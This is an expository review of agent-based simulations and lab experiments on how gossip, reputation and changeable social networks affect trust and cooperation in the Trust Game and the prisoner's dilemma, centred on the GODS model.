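In the dynamic network, after each round, an agent cuts any link to the partner with the lowest image, the worst by its own experience. It can then link to the agent with the highest reputation, the best by gossip, if the two aren't already linked. An agent that has lost all its links gets a random new one. In Boero and colleagues' model, agents changed links without any reputation, whereas in GODS they use gossip to choose new partners.

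### One cooperator's round

For example, a cooperator, A, might have 30 units and belong to a group of 20 on a dynamic network. It has playing links to B, E, F and G, uses the first set of action rules with a threshold of 0, and gives image and reputation equal weight.

B is also a cooperator. It has played with A once and treated it well, so A's image of B is 0.1. B has twice refused to invest in a defector, S, so S's image of B is −0.2. A receives a message about B that originated with S. A has heard nothing about B before, so B's reputation with A becomes 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18.

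A picks B as trustee. The average of 0.1 and −0.18 is −0.04, which is below the threshold, so A does not invest. This saves A one unit and costs B five. B's image of A falls from 0.1 to 0 because B cannot know why A refused.

E, another cooperator, picks A as trustee and invests. A thinks well of E, receives 6 units and returns 1, which brings A to 35 units. Each agent's image of the other rises by 0.1.

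After the round, A cuts its link to its worst partner, F, a defector with an image of −0.2. It then links to H, an agent it has never met, because H's reputation of 0.09 is the best A knows of. A keeps its link to B because it decides whom to drop by its own experience, and its experience with B was good. In the next round, A may pick B again and refuse again.

Full information might have prevented the mistake. Suppose five agents have played with B: three cooperators, whose images of B are each 0.1, and two defectors, whose images of B are −0.2 and −0.1. These average 0. Averaging that with A's own image of B, 0.1, gives 0.05, so A invests.

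### How often cooperators come out ahead

Cooperators finished richer on average than defectors in 43 percent of runs with full information and 31 percent of runs with gossip. These figures pool all the settings that Majewski and Giardini tested, including groups with many defectors and thresholds that a sensible cooperator would not choose, so they are not the odds for any particular group.

Cooperators did well only when the threshold was in a narrow middle range, because they kept investing in defectors when it was lower and refused one another when it was higher. Majewski found the same in the earlier version, where full information already worked at a threshold of −0.1 but gossip worked only from 0 upwards.

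Cooperators did best relative to defectors on dynamic networks, second best on static networks, and worst in the well-mixed population. On dynamic networks they came close to a lasting lead. They did better with full information than with gossip in all three settings and under every set of action rules. The third set of rules makes defectors behave well for a while, which partly explains why cooperators won most runs on both kinds of network, whatever the threshold and the share of defectors. But cooperators also needed a network, since they did not win most runs in the well-mixed population under the same rules.

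In absolute terms, cooperators did best on dynamic networks and worst on static ones. They finished with about 1.5 units more on dynamic networks than under random matching, and about 4 more than on static networks. Static networks therefore left them about 2.5 units worse off than random matching, but still improved their position against defectors, who lost more. The gap between the average cooperator and the average defector was about 7 units smaller on either network than under random matching. If that gap is mostly a lead for defectors, they must have lost about 5 or 6 units on dynamic networks and 9 or 10 on static ones.

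### How large the effects are

All of these differences have p-values close to zero, but the p-values are not very informative because, as Lofgren and colleagues warn about significance tests on simulations, the modeller chooses the number of runs. In the thesis, defectors finished about 11.6 units ahead of cooperators, with a *t*-statistic of 188 from some 340,000 runs. That lead is a little under half a standard deviation, and 100 runs would have given a *t* of about 3.

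The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is more useful because it does not grow with the number of runs. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Comparison | *t* | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators' relative position, dynamic against well-mixed | 337 | 0.33 |
| Cooperators' relative position, full information against gossip | 194 | 0.20 |
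| Everyone's resources, gossip against full information | 109 | 0.14 |
| Cooperators' relative position, dynamic against static | 100 | 0.10 |
| Cooperators' resources, dynamic against static | 101 | 0.08 |
| Cooperators' resources, dynamic against well-mixed | 34 | 0.06 |

A value of 0.33 is substantial. It means that, for some level of relative success, the share of runs reaching it is 33 percentage points higher on dynamic networks than under random matching. A value of 0.06 means that the shares of runs reaching any given level of wealth differ by at most 6 percentage points. The underlying difference of 1.5 units over a whole run is less than a third of what a cooperator earns from being trusted once. Networks robustly improve the cooperators' relative position, but their effect on the cooperators' own wealth is small in either direction.

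### Why less information makes the population richer

Gossip produced more total wealth than full information, with cooperators finishing about half a unit richer and defectors about 8 units richer.

Majewski and Giardini attribute this to cooperators investing by default when they know nothing about their partner. Every investment creates 4 units, whoever ends up with them. Cooperators refuse more often as they learn more about other agents. Under gossip, agents remain strangers for longer, so cooperators invest more often, and much of the money goes to defectors.

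That accounts for the defectors' 8 units but not for the cooperators' half. Given the payoffs, cooperators who refuse only defectors should get richer, not poorer. Majewski's explanation is that when a cooperator refuses a defector, the defector's image of that cooperator falls, and under full information that image is averaged into the cooperator's public reputation. Other cooperators then begin to refuse the cooperator too, which lowers more images, and after a few rounds exchange stops.

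By a rough count, this becomes a problem when less than a third of the population are cooperators. Suppose the population is well mixed, a share *c* are cooperators, and cooperators trust one another and refuse all defectors. Each round, a cooperator earns a good rating as trustor with probability *c*, when it trusts another cooperator, and a bad one with probability 1 − *c*, when it refuses a defector. As trustee, it earns another *c* good ratings on average, since only cooperators invest in it. Its good ratings outnumber its bad ones only if 2*c* is greater than 1 − *c*, that is, if *c* is greater than a third, so below that share honest agents get a bad reputation.

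The thesis has figures on how caution affects wealth. They are average totals per group at the end of a run, over both kinds of information, with random matching:

| Threshold | Whole group | All cooperators | All defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1,954 | 940 | 1,014 |
| −0.1 | 1,832 | 1,003 | 829 |
| 0 | 1,656 | 1,087 | 569 |
| 0.1 | 1,615 | 1,045 | 569 |
| 0.2 | 1,148 | 579 | 569 |

Raising the threshold from −0.3 to 0 increases cooperators' relative advantage but reduces growth. Cooperators gain 16 percent and defectors lose 44 percent, while the group as a whole becomes 15 percent poorer. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 has no such benefit. Cooperators lose almost half their wealth, and defectors lose nothing because they were already getting almost no investments. The drop is probably sudden because a partner's image changes in steps of 0.1. One good meeting gives a partner an image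 of 0.1, which is below 0.2, so cooperators trust strangers and then refuse them once they have proved honest.

Majewski and Giardini conclude that it is marginally better for cooperators to stay vulnerable and grow than to judge partners precisely and stagnate. For each unit that gossip adds to the average cooperator, the average defector gains about 16, so the case for ignorance rests almost entirely on the defectors' gains. It also depends on a rating rule that punishes justified refusals. Stern judging, under which refusing a bad agent earns a good score, would remove the freeze. Majewski suggests both this rule and letting only cooperators gossip as remedies.

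In a model with a more forgiving rule, wider sharing did make agents richer. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) simulates agents that learn by trial and error to harvest apples, which stop growing back where agents have picked them all. Agents can also attack one another, which removes the target from play for a while. They lose reputation for stripping the field or attacking an agent in good standing, but not for attacking one with a bad reputation. Agents collected about 50 apples each without reputation and more than 110 with any form of it. They collected the most when everyone shared opinions with everyone, but wealth was then less equal, as in GODS, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation had nowhere to rebuild it.

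The two results are compatible. Wu's agents receive a reward for a good reputation and learn to behave better, which preserves the apples. Agents in GODS cannot improve, so more information can only reduce the number of investments.

### Why static networks leave cooperators poorer

A trustor on a static network meets the same few partners repeatedly. With 20 agents and four neighbours each, two linked agents meet about 5.7 times in twelve rounds, while any two agents in a well-mixed population of that size meet about 1.3 times. Trustors therefore learn quickly from experience which neighbours defect, and stop investing in them, which is why defectors lose so much.

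The same closeness probably hurts cooperators in two ways. First, the generous default applies only to unknown partners, and on a static network none remain after a few rounds, so a cooperator with a strict threshold stops investing sooner than it would among strangers. Second, a cooperator that starts among defectors cannot move away. If three of its four neighbours are defectors, it meets one of them in 71 percent of its turns as trustor. It refuses to invest, which damages its image, and only one neighbour ever invests in it.

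On a dynamic network, a cooperator can find other partners, and new links bring new investments. Rewiring works best when agents know whom to link to. This fits the finding that cooperators on dynamic networks ended up richer under full information than under gossip, while those on static networks or in random matching ended up richer under gossip.

### Why dynamic networks make wealth less equal

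Dynamic networks increased wealth inequality, measured as the standard deviation of all agents' resources, by almost 3 units compared with the other two settings. Gossip increased it by almost 2 compared with full information. But the wealth gap between the two types was about as small on dynamic networks as on static ones, so much of the added inequality must be within each type, with some cooperators far richer than others.

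This may happen because every agent is trustor once per round, but the number of times it is trustee depends on its links, and agents earn money only as trustees. After each round, agents look for the partner with the best reputation, so links collect around a few well-known cooperators. Suppose every agent has four links, apart from a popular cooperator linked to ten other cooperators. Together, these ten pick it about 2.4 times per round, which earns it about 12 units if they all invest. A cooperator linked to only two other cooperators earns about 2.4 units. Majewski and Giardini cite work on the prisoner's dilemma in which a preference for wealthy cooperators similarly concentrated wealth in the centre of the network.

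When cooperators won, the spread of wealth was almost 5 units larger than when defectors won, but the gap between the two types was about 1.5 units smaller. Rising inequality in GODS can therefore be a sign that cooperators are doing well, though only some of them benefit. The stake is always 2, so agents cannot use their wealth to invest more, and the model leaves out the most obvious way for the rich to get richer.

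### More rounds, longer gossip, denser networks

Playing more rounds in the same time helped cooperators much more in the well-mixed population than on networks. This makes sense, because neighbours on a network already know each other. In a population of 20 with ten times as many rounds, any two agents would meet about 13 times, more often than neighbours do in a normal run.

Majewski and Giardini used the same variation to compare gossip with direct experience. When agents relied only on their own experience, the middle range of thresholds in which cooperators did well disappeared. It came back when agents played ten times as many rounds, so Majewski and Giardini conclude that gossip is about ten times as efficient as direct experience in supporting cooperation. But a smaller increase in rounds might have been enough. The ratio also depends on group size, because pairs meet less often in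 a larger group and gain experience of each other more slowly.

More gossip made little difference in a short run. When gossip accumulated over a longer time, it improved cooperators' results beyond what direct experience could achieve, and static networks benefited as well. Too much gossip could also do harm. When it spread from neighbour to neighbour without the rules about friends and enemies, agents with a lot of experience received many reports that contradicted what they had experienced. Still, spreading gossip without these rules gave almost the same overall results as the realistic rules. Majewski and Giardini infer that the advantage comes from full information and that slightly better gossip hardly matters.

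Denser playing networks made it harder for cooperators to recognise defectors. With eight neighbours instead of four, linked agents meet about 2.9 times in a run instead of 5.7, so each image is based on half as much evidence. Dynamic networks worked better than static ones when agents had many neighbours. Cooperators also did better when trustors kept more strictly to their neighbours, which gives trustors more experience with each one.

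### New partners cannot say no

In GODS, an agent chosen as a new neighbour has to accept. A defector can link to the cooperator with the best reputation it has heard of, and that cooperator will then sometimes pick the defector as trustee. Majewski and Giardini acknowledge that cooperators may be passing defectors around without ever forming a lasting group of their own.

This is plausible because, in a group with ten cooperators and ten defectors, the defectors can add up to ten links to cooperators per round, while the cooperators can cut at most ten. The rule for cutting is also weaker than it looks, because an agent drops the worst partner in its records only if the two are linked. Suppose an agent has links to two defectors, with images of −0.3 and −0.2. It cuts the first link. In the next round the first defector is still the worst partner in its records, so the agent cuts nothing,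 and the second defector stays linked until its image falls below −0.3. If the program follows the rule literally, many links to defectors survive for most of the twelve rounds.

Defectors can use the rewiring rules too. A cooperator that refuses a defector becomes one of that defector's worst partners, so the defector drops it and looks for a more trusting one. The cooperators' advantage on dynamic networks is therefore what remains after defectors have also benefited from rewiring.

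Being able to refuse partners would probably help cooperators if they have enough information to use that right. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments discussed in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), players could cut links, propose new ones and accept or reject proposals. Majewski and Giardini point out that in real life some people can turn down a bad partner, while others, such as providers who must serve every customer, cannot.

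### Gossips who have never met the person they talk about

In GODS, the friendship network and the playing network are independent. The source of a message is the target's neighbour on the friendship network, who may never have played with the target. In a well-mixed group of 25, two agents have at most a 16 percent chance of having played together after the two opening rounds, and about a 64 percent chance after all twelve. On a static network where each agent has four playing links, a random friend has a one in six chance of being one of the target's regular partners.

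A source without experience has an image of 0. Unless the program filters out such messages, the source passes on neutral news, which is then passed on as good news. With a weight of 0.9, one such message changes a deserved reputation of −0.18 to −0.018. Early gossip could therefore erase bad reputations as well as spread them, and cooperators would find it harder to recognise defectors than in a real office, where colleagues who talk about each other usually also work together.

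Majewski and Giardini name this independence as a limitation and expect that overlapping networks might have supported cooperation more often. They also warn that with overlap, a close group may repeat what it already believes. In *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (2022), agents gossip and play on the same links, and before each decision they consult the neighbours they still believe to be cooperators. This kind of gossip lowered the number of repeated meetings that cooperation needed. Unlike GODS, the model also filters the sources of gossip, so A would ignore a defector's complaint about B once A had recognised the defector.

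Majewski (2025), in *GODS*, published the program's code, so one could test an overlap by copying the friendships into the playing network and running the existing model again.

### Types that never change

Agents in GODS do not copy one another, so the 31 percent of gossip runs in which cooperators lead do not show how often cooperation would spread. If agents copied richer ones, a small lead could grow, because cooperators do better when there are more of them. But a cooperator that switched to defecting would keep its good reputation for a while.

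Fixed types also rule out one of the main effects gossip might have. A trustee that fears for its reputation may return more, but a defector in GODS always keeps everything. Majewski and Giardini based their prediction that better information helps cooperators on Fonseca and Peters (2017), whose experiments found more trust and trustworthiness with even very inaccurate gossip than with none. In another laboratory Trust Game, Sutter and a co-author found that gossip raised the players' joint earnings, but by less when messages could get lost. In GODS, by contrast, poorer information raises total wealth. The most likely reason for the difference is that real trustees can respond to gossip by becoming more honest, which gives trustors a reason to invest more.

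## Do real players behave as the models predict?

Real players behave only partly as the models predict. In experiments, people send more to partners they are linked to and drop partners who defect, as the models with changeable links assume. But they do not seem to copy richer neighbours, which is the rule behind most models of fixed networks. In the Trust Game, a network can raise trust while lowering trustworthiness, or the reverse.

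### Building a network before trusting

In *Social Networks and Trust*, Di Cagno and Sciubba (2008) had 108 economics students in Rome play in groups of six. In one part of the experiment, a linking game of at least 15 rounds, players proposed links to one another, and a link formed if both players wanted it. A player earned 100 points for everyone they could reach, directly or through others, and lost 90 or 120 points for each direct link.

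The other part was a single Trust Game. Each player received 1,000 points and could send any amount to one other member of the group, and the amount sent was tripled as usual. Players kept the same icon in both parts, so they could recognise each other. Six groups built the network first, six played the Trust Game first, knowing that the linking game would follow, and six played only the Trust Game. The last three rows below are calculated from the individual offers.

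| | Trust Game only | Network first | Trust Game first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | 579 | 232 | 552 |
| Players who sent nothing | 0 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Returned per unit sent, average of individual trustees | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Returned per unit sent, all money together | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trustor's points after the return | 609 | 878 | 805 |
| Points per player, both roles together | 2,157 | 1,464 | 2,104 |

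Players who had already built a network together sent less than half as much as strangers did. Their trustees returned the same average share as strangers if every trustee counts equally, but a larger share if every point counts equally, because strangers often kept the largest investments. Of the six strangers who sent all 1,000 points, five got nothing back.

In their journal article *Trust, trustworthiness and social networks*, Di Cagno and Sciubba (2010) concluded that players who had built a network trusted less but chose more trustworthy recipients, and that profits in the Trust Game were higher. In the earlier figures, only the trustors made higher profits. Like the cautious cooperators in the first section's example, they finished with more because they risked less. The average player, counting both roles, earned about a third less.

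The two versions give different results for the groups that played the Trust Game first. The journal article reports more trust and trustworthiness, which it attributes to the prospect of meeting again. In the working paper, trust was no higher than among strangers and only returns rose. Those returns varied widely between groups. In one group, trustees returned none of the 4,400 points sent, and in another they returned 4,820 of 5,200. With six groups per condition, differences this large can easily produce an apparent effect.

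Past links influenced how much trustors sent to each recipient. After the linking game, each proposal a trustor had made to the recipient added about 38 points to the offer, but each proposal the recipient had not matched reduced it by about 36. Trustors also offered less to recipients with many links. Trustees' link histories had no significant effect on how much they returned.

### Do links show who is honest?

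Alberti, Conte and colleagues (2024), in *On the relational aspects of trust and trustworthiness*, tested whether people can use a network to find honest trustees. In groups of six, 420 players, mostly students in Jena, played a Trust Game, then at least 30 rounds of a similar linking game, then another Trust Game. Trustors had to divide all of their 14 to 16 units among the other five players, so the experiment measured whom people trusted rather than how much. Trustees stated in advance what they would return for every possible amount, without knowing who had sent it.

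Before the linking game, 81 percent of trustors divided their money as equally as possible. Afterwards, only 47 percent did, and the rest favoured partners with whom they had often been linked. The effect was modest. Each additional round as direct partners raised a trustee's chance of receiving a given unit of money by 0.18 percentage points, from a base of 20 percent, so thirty such rounds would add about five points.

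The trustees they favoured were no more honest than the others. Trustors earned 8.42 units with their original choices. If trustees had kept their original return rates, the later choices would have earned 8.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after the linking game, trustees returned 17 percent of what they received, down from 20 percent, and trustors earned only 6.42. Alberti and colleagues suggest that trustees had come to expect larger investments from their partners, and so were less impressed by amounts they would have found generous from a stranger.

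Trustees could see who had sent them money in Rome but not in Jena. Alberti and colleagues therefore attribute the higher returns among connected players in Di Cagno and Sciubba's experiment to reciprocity between two people who each know who the other is. This mechanism is closer to direct reciprocity than to the sorting in Boero and colleagues' model. But sorting was unlikely in Jena because trustors there had seen only how others formed links, whereas the simulated trustors had seen what others returned.

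### Choosing a partner

People may also trust more simply because they can choose whom to trust. Slonim and Garbarino (2008), in *Increases in trust and altruism from partner selection*, compared chosen with assigned partners in the Trust Game and in a modified Dictator Game, in which one player gives money and the other makes no decision. Players sent more in both games when they chose their partners, and the increase was larger in the Trust Game, where there was more to gain.

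They predicted this because trustors who can choose their partners pick those they trust more. Suppose a trustor would send 6 units to one kind of partner and 2 to another. If its partners are assigned and half are of each kind, it sends 4 on average. If it can choose and picks the first kind, it sends 6, although it would still send each kind the same amount as before. Trust rises through similar partner selection in Boero and colleagues' simulations. A model that pairs everyone at random will therefore underestimate trust in markets where people pick their partners.

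The higher investments do not show that trustees behaved better. Di Cagno and Sciubba mention an experiment by Eckel and Wilson in which choice raised reciprocity as well as trust. But in Jena, where trustors also chose whom to favour, trustees returned less.

### Paying for a link that carries news

A link can also help by carrying information, so people may be willing to pay for one. Frey, Buskens and Corten (2019), in *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness*, tested this with 342 participants in Utrecht. Two trustors each played three Trust Games with the same trustee. If a trustor did not invest, both players earned 30 points. If the trustor invested and the trustee was honest, both earned 50. If the trustee cheated, the trustor earned nothing and the trustee usually earned 100, but some "friendly" trustees earned nothing by cheating. Trustors knew only the probability of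 meeting a friendly trustee, which was 5, 20 or 40 percent.

The link let the two trustors see each other's games. In some sessions, the experimenters imposed it or ruled it out. In others, the trustors could buy it for 20 points each if both agreed, or the trustee could buy it for 40. Each price was a third of the most the buyer could gain, because each trustor would gain 60 points and the trustee 120 if the link turned complete distrust into complete honesty.

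An earlier game-theoretic model shows when such a purchase makes sense. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, assumed that both trustors play the trustee in every round, that another round follows with probability *w*, and that trustors never invest again after they learn of a betrayal. With the payoffs from Utrecht, cheating brings the trustee 50 points more than honesty once, and then costs 20 points per round for each trustor who stops investing. If *n* trustors stop, honesty pays when

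$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times 20n \ge 50$$

Without the link, only the cheated trustor stops trusting, and trust requires *w* to be at least 0.71. With the link, both trustors stop, and 0.56 is enough. Between these values, a link can make trust possible. At *w* = 0.6, it would earn each trustor 50 more points and the trustee 100 more. Trust fails below 0.56 even with the link and can survive above 0.71 without it, so a link should be most valuable when the temptation to cheat is neither very strong nor very weak.

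In the experiment, the link increased both trust and trustworthiness. Trustors invested more readily when the players had chosen the link than when the experimenters had imposed it. Frey and colleagues had expected this, because trustors who pay for information are probably those who use it most, and a trustee who pays for the link may signal honest intentions. But the predicted peak did not appear, as neither the players' willingness to buy the link nor its effect varied systematically with the share of friendly trustees. The players did pay for information, but the experiment does not show that they calculated when it would be most valuable.

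### Fixed and changeable networks in the prisoner's dilemma

The larger experiments that compare fixed and changeable networks use the prisoner's dilemma. In one, David Melamed and his colleagues recruited 1,979 people online and assigned them to 16 conditions, according to Northwestern University's summary. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) reports 2,675 participants, which probably includes supplementary conditions. Participants started with four links on average and played 16 rounds. Cooperating with a partner cost 50 units and gave that partner 100.

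The conditions differed in whether links could change, how clustered the network was (how often a player's neighbours were also linked to each other), and what players knew about potential partners. Players who could change links in every round cooperated almost all the time after two or three rounds. Seeing potential partners' reputations affected whom they linked to, but not how much they cooperated. Clustering was associated with more cooperation on fixed networks but made no difference on networks that could change.

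In most network experiments, a player makes one choice that applies to all neighbours. When Melamed, Harrell and Simpson let players choose separately for each partner, fixed networks produced as much cooperation as changeable ones. Players who choose separately can punish a defector without harming their other partners, so they have less need to leave. Trustors normally choose separately for each trustee, which suggests that a fixed network may protect real trustors better than the models of memoryless agents imply.

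However, *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* also describes an experiment in which cooperation was higher when players could break links. Participants in this experiment played an independent repeated game with each partner. They mostly broke links with defectors, and the clusters that formed consisted mainly of cooperators.

### Does a changeable network need reputation?

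Melamed, Harrell and Simpson concluded that the ability to change links is enough to sustain cooperation. The critics who dispute this had run their own experiment, reported in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2015). In it, 243 people played for 25 rounds in groups of 17 to 25. For each cooperating neighbour, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. After each round, players could cut any links and propose up to five new ones. They were shown none, one, three or five of every participant's past actions.

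When players had no record of each other's past actions, cooperation averaged 24 percent. It was 49 percent when they saw the last action, 58 percent when they saw the last three and 59 percent when they saw the last five. Without records, players kept adding links until the network contained 85 percent of all possible links, compared with about 61 percent in the other groups. Players without records knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they could not identify the defectors.

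In *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro, Moreno and Sánchez objected that the 2018 experiment's condition without reputation still included reputation. Players knew each current partner's last action when they decided whether to cooperate and whom to drop, and lacked only the reputations of potential partners. Defectors could therefore expect to lose links, which is a strong reason to cooperate.

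| Condition | Knows what each partner did | Knows strangers' records | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, no records | No | No | 24% |
| 2015, last action | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| 2015, last five actions | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| 2018, no reputation | Yes | No | Close to 100% |
| 2018, with reputation | Yes | Yes | Close to 100% |

Much of the dispute is about terminology. The 2018 players did not need news from third parties, but they did have an image of their partners. The results are compatible if changeable links promote cooperation only when players know which partner cheated them, and knowledge about strangers adds little.

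The two experiments' percentages are not comparable, because the payoffs also differed. In the 2015 game, a player earned nothing from a defecting neighbour whatever they did, so they lost nothing by keeping the link. In the 2018 game, a player who cooperated with a defector lost 50 units, which gave cooperators a reason to cut the link. Cuesta and colleagues use the same difference in payoffs to explain why an earlier experiment with changeable links found more cooperation than theirs.

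Boero and colleagues' simulations resemble the 2018 condition without reputation, but trust rose much less in the simulations. This is probably because real players, unlike the simulated trustees, can become more honest when they risk losing a partner.

### What carries over to the Trust Game

The threat of losing a partner should affect a trustee much as it affects a player in the 2018 experiment. That player earns 50 per round with a cooperating partner and could earn 100 once by defecting. A trustee who returns half, as in the first section's example, can also double one round's earnings by cheating, so cheating stops being profitable after about the same number of rounds.

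In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect out of greed or in self-defence, and the experimenter sees the same choice in both cases. A trustor in the Trust Game gains nothing by cheating, so refusing to invest is mostly caution. A 60 percent cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma therefore can't be converted into a level of trust or trustworthiness, and the experiments in Rome and Jena suggest that the two can change independently.

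A trustor can also avoid a dishonest trustee by sending nothing, without cutting the link. In the standard prisoner's dilemma with one choice for all neighbours, a player can stop helping a defector while still helping everyone else only by cutting the link. Changeable links should therefore protect trustors less than players in the prisoner's dilemma, and their main benefit to trustors would be access to better trustees.

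The order of moves also matters. A trustee knows whether the trustor has invested and can repay trust at once, even in a single meeting between strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, players move at the same time and can respond only in the next round. This makes repeated meetings and lasting links more important there, so an experiment that finds a large effect of links in the prisoner's dilemma may overstate their effect in the Trust Game.

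### How far the models' assumptions hold

The experiments support the assumption that people choose partners by their past behaviour. Cuesta and colleagues found that players' acceptance of a proposed link depended on just two facts about the other player, the last action and the share of cooperative actions:

$$r = w\,C_{\text{last}} + (1 - w)\,\bar{C}$$

Here *r* is the reputation, *C*<sub>last</sub> is 1 if the player last cooperated and 0 otherwise, and *C̄* is the share of recorded actions that were cooperative. The weight *w* was 0.28 when players saw three actions and 0.165 when they saw five. With five actions, someone who cooperated four times and then defected scored 0.67, the same as someone who cooperated three times, including the last.

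The last action also counts towards the share, so its total weight was about one half with three actions on record and one third with five. This supports models in which recent behaviour matters most, but the weight is lower than the 0.9 that GODS gives the latest piece of gossip. The result also fits poorly with Boero and colleagues' rule, under which agents react only to a fall since the last period.

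Cooperators in the models are often fixed types, and real people do differ in lasting ways. Trustees in Jena reported what they would return for each amount they might receive, both before and after the linking game, and for more than three quarters of them the two sets of answers had a correlation above 0.9. A trustee who halved every return would also have a perfect correlation, so this shows that people kept their pattern of returns, not that they stayed equally honest. Real cooperators are less consistent than simulated ones. Most players in the 2015 experiment cooperated no more than two or three times in a row, which helps explain why the average link lasted only two or three rounds.

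It is also uncertain whether selfish people respond to changeable links. In the 2017 experiment by Melamed and colleagues, the effect of changeable links on egoists was not significant when all players in a network were of the same type. But the estimated effect was two thirds of that on prosocial players (0.65 compared with 0.98), and the experiment may have been too small to detect it. A model in which defectors never change therefore probably understates the effect partner choice can have.

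Cuesta and colleagues cite experiments on fixed networks that contradict the assumption that people copy neighbours who earn more. Players did not base their decisions on payoffs. They cooperated more when their neighbours had cooperated and when they had cooperated themselves in the previous round, and cooperation declined whatever the shape of the network. Kumar and colleagues' agents also lost trust on almost every fixed network, but they did so because they copied higher earners. The shared outcome is therefore weak evidence for that mechanism, and even weaker evidence for models in which trust survives because agents copy successful neighbours.

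Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, also think imitation rules mostly do not apply to experiments like theirs. They built a model from the behaviour of players in seven groups of 20. An agent's probability of cooperating depends on its neighbours' records. For example, if the neighbours cooperated in an average of three of their last five rounds, the probability is 0.95 × 3/5, or 57 percent.

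That experiment also casts doubt on the assumption, made in many models with reputation, that public scores are accurate. Players could spend 4 points per round to make their record look one cooperative act better, and nobody could tell which records were false. Cooperation survived, but dishonest players deceived honest ones. The model matched the results best when half of the agents were cheaters, who defected outright 30 percent of the time and bought a better record when theirs fell below their neighbours' average.

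Models that let trustors report on trustees without effort have a similar problem. Frey and colleagues cite experiments in which people shared much less information when sharing carried a small cost. With the cost, trust and trustworthiness were lower than when sharing was free, but still higher than when nobody could share. In another experiment they cite, many trustees hid their identity when it cost nothing to do so, which kept their reputation from following them.

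Finally, real hubs may be less influential than simulated ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation*, analysed experiments on small fixed networks in which a few central players received oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust, or a placebo. Oxytocin increased trust in the Trust Game, but only locally. By contrast, in the simulations by Lim and Masuda and by Galamba, trust spread outwards from honest hubs because their neighbours copied them.

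In the same series, a change among central players did spread in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The minimum share that central players would accept averaged 47 percent after oxytocin, compared with 43 percent under placebo, and the less connected players raised their minimum from 47 to 49 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the threat of rejection, which forces all of a central player's neighbours to make fairer offers. A player who trusts more cannot put that pressure on the rest of the network.
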